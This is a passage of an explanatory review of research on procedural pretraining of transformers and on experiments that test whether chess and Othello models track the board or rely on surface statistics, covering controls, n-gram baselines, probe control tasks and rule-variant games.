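In one experiment, researchers took the best kind of sequence for each task and shuffled its tokens before training the model on them. This kept the same tokens but removed the rule that arranged them. Retrieval fell to 10.3 percent, about the same as with no first stage of training, so exposure to the tokens alone isn't enough to improve retrieval.

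Shuffling destroys local patterns as well as the rule, and a model might benefit from learning only which tokens tend to follow which. Hu and colleagues therefore generated imitations of their bracket data that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but ignored bracket matching. None worked as well as real brackets, but the imitation based on triples came closest, so local patterns may account for part of the benefit.

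Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, ran the same control on sequences generated by recurrent networks with random weights. The original sequences lowered the later loss on text by 0.026 to 0.052, depending on how much noise the text contained. The imitations lowered it by at most 0.014 and sometimes raised it. In this experiment, nearly all of the benefit depended on patterns longer than three tokens.

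After the first stage, Jiang and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. The advantage disappeared on every task except sorting, where some of it remained. Adding random noise to the weights removed the advantage gradually. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how the weights are arranged, and choosing a better starting size for them couldn't replace it.

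**Sharper attention.** Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which separately decide how much to draw on each earlier token. Jiang and colleagues measured how concentrated a head's attention is by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. In a model that had started with stack sequences and then learned retrieval, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 and three had about 3.0. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to attention spread evenly over about two tokens and about 20.

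Keeping only the three sharpest heads from the first stage and resetting the others preserved the benefit, while keeping the three least sharp heads did not. The researchers then trained a new model without a first stage and added a penalty that pushed three of its heads to an entropy of 0.8. This model did far worse at retrieval than the one with the transferred heads. Concentrated attention seems to be a by-product of learning which tokens to attend to, and forcing a head to concentrate its attention doesn't produce that learning.

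### Keeping only some of the layers

Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the first stage, Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention weights or the MLP weights and reset the rest to random values. The table shows the effect on retrieval.

| First stage | Keep everything | Keep attention only | Keep MLPs only |
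|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Copy | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reverse | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Remove repeats | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |

Pretraining on copying looks almost useless unless one discards the MLPs. The attention layers had learned something very useful for retrieval, but the MLPs had learned something that interfered. A modest overall gain can therefore hide a large gain in one part of the network and a large loss in another. But with balanced brackets, neither the attention layers nor the MLPs were useful without the other, so we can't conclude that attention layers generally store the ability to retrieve.

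The useful parts can also come from different models. Jiang and colleagues combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove repeats with the MLPs of one trained on the cellular automaton. After training on each task, the combined network averaged 89.3 percent across retrieval, the two kinds of addition, and sorting, while a network without the first stage of training averaged 57.4 percent.

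For code without comments, keeping only the attention layers again worked best. For ordinary text, keeping only the MLPs worked better, and the model then needed 42 percent of the web text to match ordinary training, instead of 55 percent. This is puzzling because other research suggests that MLPs store facts, and procedural data contain no facts about the world.

Hu and colleagues found evidence that attention matters for text too. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that was most important for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on text, switched off the other half, and measured how well it still predicted text. It did better than when they kept a random half or the half that had mattered less for brackets. The model was apparently still using heads it had developed for brackets. The two results needn't conflict, because Hu and colleagues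 used different sequences and compared only attention heads with one another, so they didn't test how much the MLPs contributed.

### From abstract sequences to molecules

If the first stage teaches general operations, it should also help with data other than language and code. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), using a transformer that reads molecules as strings of characters. They trained it on procedural data, then on 250,000 molecules, and finally on about 4,000 molecules whose tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water had been measured.

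Training the model first to reverse sequences reduced its error in predicting this property by 4.8 percent. By comparison, a published version trained on about 100 million molecules had an error 5.4 percent lower than the one trained on 250,000. On a set of only 642 molecules, though, four of the five kinds of procedural data increased the average error, and the published model also did worse, so that set may be too small for a meaningful comparison.

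Bracket sequences gave the model a head start on molecules, but it faded after a few passes through the data. Friedemann and colleagues had expected brackets to be especially helpful, because the notation for molecules uses them to mark branches. Reversal, which has no obvious counterpart in the notation, helped more in the end. In a simpler version of the experiment, without the 250,000 molecules, shuffling the tokens removed the benefit of all five kinds of sequence.

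Too much procedural training hurt later performance. In the same simpler version, 6,000 steps on balanced brackets with 128 types reduced the later error by 9.6 percent, but 24,000 steps increased it by 13.3 percent. By then the model predicted brackets almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only the attention layers, the benefit of brackets survived the longer training, which suggests that the MLPs had become too specialized. A model can therefore improve on the procedural task without learning more that it can use elsewhere.

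Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, first trained very small models for 60,000 steps on the kinds of sequence used by Jiang and colleagues. On three of four collections of text and code, these models ended up slightly worse than models that skipped this stage.

### Models trained only on text

The controls are good evidence that some procedural sequences teach a network operations it can reuse. The benefit depends on the rule behind the sequences and on a specific arrangement of weights, and at least some of the attention heads involved remain important after training on text. It is less certain what the operations are. Brackets plausibly teach the network to look up an earlier item, but researchers didn't trace the computation step by step in these experiments, the way they partly have for the Othello model.

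These results are also weak evidence about how a model trained only on text works. Such a model can reach the same loss by training on more text. It may have learned the same lookup operation later in training, or it may predict equally well using a collection of narrower shortcuts. The heads that Hu and colleagues identified developed during the bracket stage, so a model that skipped that stage may not have an equivalent. Finding out would require examining and editing the text-only model itself.

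Even when a model is first trained on procedural data, the method it ends up using may depend heavily on the text it sees later. Guo and colleagues mixed random tokens into the text and measured how much of the model's attention went from one random token to another, where there is nothing to learn. When training on text began, models already trained on procedural data had more of this attention than models with no earlier training. Within 2,000 steps they had less, and the difference lasted for the rest of training. Training on procedural data changed what the models later learned from the text, but did not itself teach them to ignore noise.

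Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that a model can eventually learn from text much of what it would gain from first training on procedural data. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generated the procedural data, keeping the versions that helped most. A small model trained first on this data needed 57 percent as many steps on text or code to match the perplexity of an unprepared model after 2,000 steps, and 83 percent as many to match it after 10,000. The relative advantage shrank with training, but equal perplexity wouldn't mean that the two models had learned to predict text in the same way.

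## How to design a comparison that separates the explanations

Chess suits this experiment because public archives hold enough human games to match the size of a very large random set. In the basic design, researchers train the same transformer once on human games and once on random games, then compare legality errors. Each explanation of the gap predicts what happens when researchers change one feature and keep the rest fixed.

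| Explanation of the gap | Change that isolates it | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The random set is larger | Use equal numbers of tokens and training steps, at several sizes | Most of the gap disappears at equal size |
| Random games reach more varied positions | Equalize the number of different positions, with tokens held fixed | The gap shrinks |
| Random games reward every legal move | Keep the same games, but make all legal moves the target | The gap shrinks, although the positions still differ |
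| The test games resemble one training set | Test every model on every source | Each model does best on its own source |
| The games differ in length | Match lengths and compare models at the same move number | The gap disappears at equal move numbers |
| The human-trained model relies on surface statistics | Train on sources between random and expert play, and score simple counting models on the same positions | With few random moves, the model fails where the counting models fail; with more, it pulls ahead of them |

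### Amount, variety and reward

The random and human datasets should have the same number of tokens, not the same number of games, because random chess games are much longer than human ones. Both models should also train for the same number of passes over their data, because repeating the same games adds training steps but no new moves.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal matched their chess models another way, comparing them when they predicted ordinary positions about equally well. At 9.7 million parameters, a model trained only on games without a check needed 600 million tokens to predict these positions as well as an ordinary model did after 200 million. Their losses were comparable because all the models learned from human games. A model trained on human games can't be matched by loss with one trained on random games, since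 the lowest possible losses differ.

Their models also help to separate the effect of having varied positions in the training data from the effect of being trained to predict the moves played in them. One model was trained on games without checks. Another was trained on ordinary games, with the replies to check included in its input but excluded from its loss. If exposure to the positions were enough, the second model should have handled checks better than the first. At the first check of new games, it gave 42.6 percent of its probability to legal replies, compared with 45.3 percent for the model trained without checks and 84.7 percent for the ordinary model. Each figure comes from one run, so the small difference between the first two models may mean nothing, but the second model's large gap from the ordinary model suggests that a model learns little about a kind of move from having it in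 the input without being trained to predict it.

The same technique would work for comparing data sources. Researchers could generate engine games with occasional random moves and train two models on them. The loss would skip the random moves for the first model and an equal number of moves picked at random from the games for the second. Both models would train on the same games, so if the second did better on unfamiliar positions, the improvement would have to come from predicting the random moves.

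Researchers also need to measure how familiar a test is. Rohekar and colleagues took the last two to six moves of each random test sequence and counted how often they occurred in the championship training games, cut to the same length. They did the same for human games held out of training, and the counts differed clearly. Matching average length isn't enough, because accuracy can depend on how far into a game the model is. In their tests, the Othello model was least accurate in the middle of random games, whereas a chess model's accuracy fell steadily as random games went on.

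### Engines that sometimes move at random

An engine can generate games anywhere between expert and random play. Suppose it picks a random legal move with probability ε and otherwise plays its preferred move. With K legal moves, the preferred move has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and every other legal move has probability ε/K. The next table applies these formulas to ten legal moves. Its last column gives the extra loss if a model wrongly treats one of the non-preferred moves as almost certainly illegal, giving it a probability of 0.001 and dividing the remaining probability among the other nine moves in the correct proportions.

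| Random choices | Probability of each other legal move | Lowest possible loss | Extra loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 nats | none |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50 nats | 0.014 nats |
| 40% | 4% | 1.44 nats | 0.109 nats |
| 100% | 10% | 2.30 nats | 0.367 nats |

Making a small share of moves random adds a lot of variety to the positions but only slightly raises the penalty for ruling out a legal move. At 10 percent, the engine departs from its preferred move on 9 percent of turns, so about 85 percent of games include a departure within 20 moves. The penalty, however, is only about 1/26 of what it is under fully random play. If legality error falls sharply between 0 and 10 percent, variety is the more likely cause. A fall that comes mostly at higher shares would point to the penalty.

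Developers already use mixtures like these to widen their training data. For *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) generated 12.3 million games of Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and chose moves at random in 10 percent of positions. They also generated 2.5 million games of Connect Four, choosing moves at random 40 percent of the time. They didn't compare different shares of random moves, so their results can't show how much those moves helped.

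Neither end of the scale is always the more varied one. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes models that learn to simulate Atari video games. It argues that a model trained only on random actions will fail at later stages of a game, which random actions never reach, and that one trained only on a skilled player's actions will fail when a new player acts differently. The data collection therefore begins with random actions and shifts to the skilled player. At step i of 100,000, the probability of a random action is

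p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5.

This falls to 40 percent after about 1,000 steps and to 20 percent after 10,000. Over the whole collection, only about 9 percent of the actions are random.

### Models that only count

The claim that a model learned only "surface statistics" is vague until someone measures how well such statistics predict the data. The usual tool is an n-gram model, which predicts the next item by counting short sequences. A 4-gram model finds every place in the training games where the last three moves occurred in that order, and predicts the move that most often followed. If that sequence never occurred, the model uses the last two moves.

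The counting model must learn from the same games as the transformer. In Othello, there are at most 60 × 59 × 58 × 57, or about 11.7 million, ordered sequences of four different squares. The 20 million random games of Li and colleagues contain about 1.2 billion moves, enough to see each sequence roughly 100 times on average. Their championship games contain fewer than 7 million moves, less than one per sequence. Human players repeat common sequences, so those still occur often, but the larger set makes it possible to count much longer sequences.

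N-gram models take little enough compute that each one can be tested on every source. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports n-gram models for seven groups of players, divided by rating. Each model was trained on one group's games and tested on games from all seven, which gave 49 combinations.

A second baseline predicts each move from the move number alone. For move 20 in Othello, it picks the square that players most often chose on move 20 in the training games. A slightly stronger version also excludes squares already played in the current game. The difference between the two shows how much predicting legal moves depends on tracking which squares are occupied.

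Sorting the transformer's errors by the rule they break, as *From States to Dynamics* does, gives some detail about their causes. A move onto an occupied square suggests that the model has lost track of which moves have been played. Other illegal moves are more likely to come from misreading the colours or whose turn it is.

The baselines make errors on different test sets easier to compare. If E_b is the baseline's error and E_m the model's, the share of the baseline's errors that the model avoids is

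(E_b − E_m)/E_b.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent error rate on each of two test sets. If the baseline's error rate is 20 percent on the first and 6 percent on the second, the model makes 75 percent fewer errors than the baseline on the first but only 17 percent fewer on the second.

A more demanding test uses positions where counting moves doesn't help. Marosi and Antal found 18,701 pairs of chess positions with the same two candidate moves for a piece, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. Ranking moves by frequency puts the same move first in both positions, so it never gets both right. Among models trained without any checks in their data, one with 9.7 million parameters got both right in 65 percent of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78 percent. Ordinary models of those sizes scored 93 and 97 percent. An n-gram model should be given the same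 test, because different moves led to the two positions and it might use them to score above zero.

Counting models can also agree with a transformer without explaining it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built rules from n-gram counts. Their top predictions matched those of language models 79 percent of the time on simple children's stories and 68 percent on Wikipedia. Some of that agreement must come from words that any competent predictor would get right. Positions where the counting model is wrong are more informative, especially if the transformer makes the same mistake.

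### Probes with arbitrary labels

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech labels each word had from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of those 45 labels at random and kept it the same in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label.

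Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorize almost anything. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The same reversal could happen between a model trained on human-made data and one trained on random data, so each model needs its own control.

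For a board game, the arbitrary label could be a made-up board for each combination of move number and latest move. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a second control that would also suit games. Its probes use activations from different points in a written chain of reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run will succeed. Insertions from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing which point an activation came from. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control. In Othello, shuffling boards among games at the same move number would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from how full the board is.

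Control tasks are an imperfect check because a high score can come partly from the language model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.5 percent on arbitrary labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned little. The labels are random but depend on the word, which the model's activations identify very well. An untrained network is a useful second baseline. In the Othello experiment, nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone could not compute the board state.

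A similar control works for training. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had not learned to answer check and trained them either on the correct replies or on replies with the move labels consistently swapped. Models starting from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either rule. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the swapped rule as for the real one, so their earlier training had prepared them for the real rule specifically. Running this test on a human-trained and a random-trained model would show how much each had learned about a rule before that learning was visible in its probabilities.

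Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, as Beckmann and colleagues found for the taxi model trained on shortest routes. Researchers should therefore pair every probe with an intervention, using an edit of the same size in a random direction as the control. They also need to run the intervention on both models, which Li and colleagues apparently didn't do for their main test.

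### Changing the rules of Othello

Another approach keeps the board and the form of the data but changes the rules. *MetaOthello*, by Chawla and colleagues, does this with two variants of ordinary (Classic) Othello. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. DelFlank has a different starting position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A third variant, Iago, keeps the Classic rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

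All the games consist of random legal moves. For each kind of game, Chawla and colleagues trained one model on 20 million games. They trained other models on 40 million games, half from each of two kinds. Every model had eight layers, and they trained each for 250 passes through its data. On their score, where 1 is the best possible prediction, the single-game models reached 0.988 to 0.997 and the mixed models reached 0.983 to 0.996.

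They then measured the similarity between the directions that linear probes use to read each game's board in a mixed model, where 1 means the directions are the same. They also looked for the rotation that best lines up one game's directions with the other's.

| Compared with Classic | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
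| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The last row is essential because a freely chosen rotation makes even unrelated directions look fairly similar. The right baseline for Iago's 0.98 is therefore 0.68 rather than 0.03, and 0.98 is still well above it. Chawla and colleagues also fed Classic games into the mixed model and rotated its activations in one of the first seven layers. The model then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

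Iago doesn't rule out surface statistics, though. Scrambling the tokens renames the moves but keeps every pattern of which move follows which, so n-gram tables built from the original and scrambled data would also match after renaming. The result shows the representation doesn't depend on the names of the squares.

NoMidFlip is a better test of state tracking. It is identical to Classic until a player traps at least three discs in a line. If black traps four white discs, Classic flips all four, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle two white. From then on, the same moves produce different boards and often different legal moves. A mixed model has to infer which game is being played or split its predictions between the two.

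Chawla and colleagues compared probes that identify the game with a baseline that received only the moves and move numbers. Probes on the first four layers did no better than the baseline, but those on the last four were about 90 percent accurate. The model had therefore computed something that can't be simply read from the moves.

They traced this to a small part of the fourth and fifth layers and tested it by editing the activations there. On sequences legal in both games, they looked at moves legal in only one. Classic's share of the probability on these moves was 0.48 before any edit. Pushing the activations towards Classic raised it to 0.68, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to another attention head in the fifth layer, and it had no effect.

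The DelFlank results show that a model's representation can depend strongly on what its training data require. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 were still legal as Classic games after five moves, and about 19 after ten. On later sequences that were legal in both games, a probe recovered the Classic board with about 99 percent accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67 percent. The model had almost never needed a DelFlank board for such sequences in the random training data, and it had not learned to keep one there.

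Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, at a single size, and used no expert games. Nobody has an archive of human NoMidFlip games, but researchers could use an engine to generate training games for both versions of the game, with different shares of random moves. They could then test the models on move sequences that lead to different boards under the two sets of rules. An n-gram model trained on the same games would show how many of the correct predictions can be made without tracking the board.

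Researchers can also train a model on only part of a rule. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. In new positions with knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39 to 35 percent, and training on ordinary moves caused the same fall. The model had learned to answer one kind of check but had not learned the general rule that a king may not stay under attack. The experiment used one small model and one run for each kind of reply.

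### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose researchers train a chess model on human games and another on random games, first with 10 million tokens each and then with 1 billion. They match game lengths and training steps, and they test each model on both sources. On the surface-statistics account, a human-trained model learns habits of play, which improve with more data but are little help in random games. Its legality errors might look like this:

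| Invented figures: surface statistics | 10 million tokens, human test | 10 million tokens, random test | 1 billion tokens, human test | 1 billion tokens, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 5% | 25% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Trained on random games | 18% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On the too-little-data account, either source teaches the model to track the board once there are enough games:

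| Invented figures: too little data | 10 million tokens, human test | 10 million tokens, random test | 1 billion tokens, human test | 1 billion tokens, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 5% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Trained on random games | 18% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The original Othello comparison corresponds to the 5 percent in the top left and the 0.1 percent in the bottom right. Both accounts predict this gap, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Training the models on equal-sized sets and testing each on its own kind of game can't distinguish them either. Both accounts predict that the human-trained model does better with 10 million tokens, as Yuan and Søgaard found for small Othello sets, and that the random-trained model does slightly better with 1 billion.

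The human-trained model's error rate on random games distinguishes the two accounts. It would fall from 25 to 20 percent under the first account and from 25 to 0.5 percent under the second. The gap between the human-trained and random-trained models on these games starts at 5 percentage points. It would grow to 19.9 points under the first account and shrink to 0.4 under the second.

An error rate of 20 percent would not settle the explanation, because human games might contain too few unusual positions, or training on them might not reward unpopular moves. The researchers could retrain the model on the same human games with all legal moves as the target, as Balogh and Jelasity did. If the error fell to 2 percent, the missing reward would explain most of the problem. If it stayed near 20 percent, they could test whether the games lack variety by adding random moves and leaving those moves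 out of the loss. Surface statistics would become the best explanation if neither change helped, an n-gram model failed in the same positions, and edits to the model's internal board had little effect on its predictions.

A difference between error rates of 20 and 0.5 percent is easy to detect, but chance could produce some of the smaller differences. With 10,000 independent test positions, for example, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent mean about 10 and 20 illegal moves. Positions from the same game aren't independent, so researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole games. Several training runs for each cell would show how much the results depend on the random starting parameters.

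### What remains out of reach

Researchers can't make human and random games equal in every respect. They could select human games that together cover as many different positions as the random ones, but the selection would favour odd openings, weak players and long endgames. A closer match would therefore make the result less informative about ordinary human play.

If a transformer beats a counting model, that shows only that it isn't relying solely on the statistics that the model counts. It might use longer or more complicated patterns, and nobody can test them all. Some sets of patterns are even equivalent to a rule, as with the thousand or so local patterns that together amount to Othello's rule for legal moves. Accuracy can't settle whether a transformer that uses all of them knows the rule or just a collection of patterns, because that depends on how we define knowing the rule.

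Sampling games cannot prove that a model is sound, however many are sampled. If a model makes no illegal move in N independent positions, the usual 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N. A million positions without a mistake would put the limit at 0.0003 percent, but only for positions from the same source. An opponent looking for mistakes could still steer the game to a position where the model fails.

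The results are also specific to the type of network tested, since another type may learn far more from the same games, as Walker and Lyons found. The design's main measure, legality error, does not apply to ordinary text.
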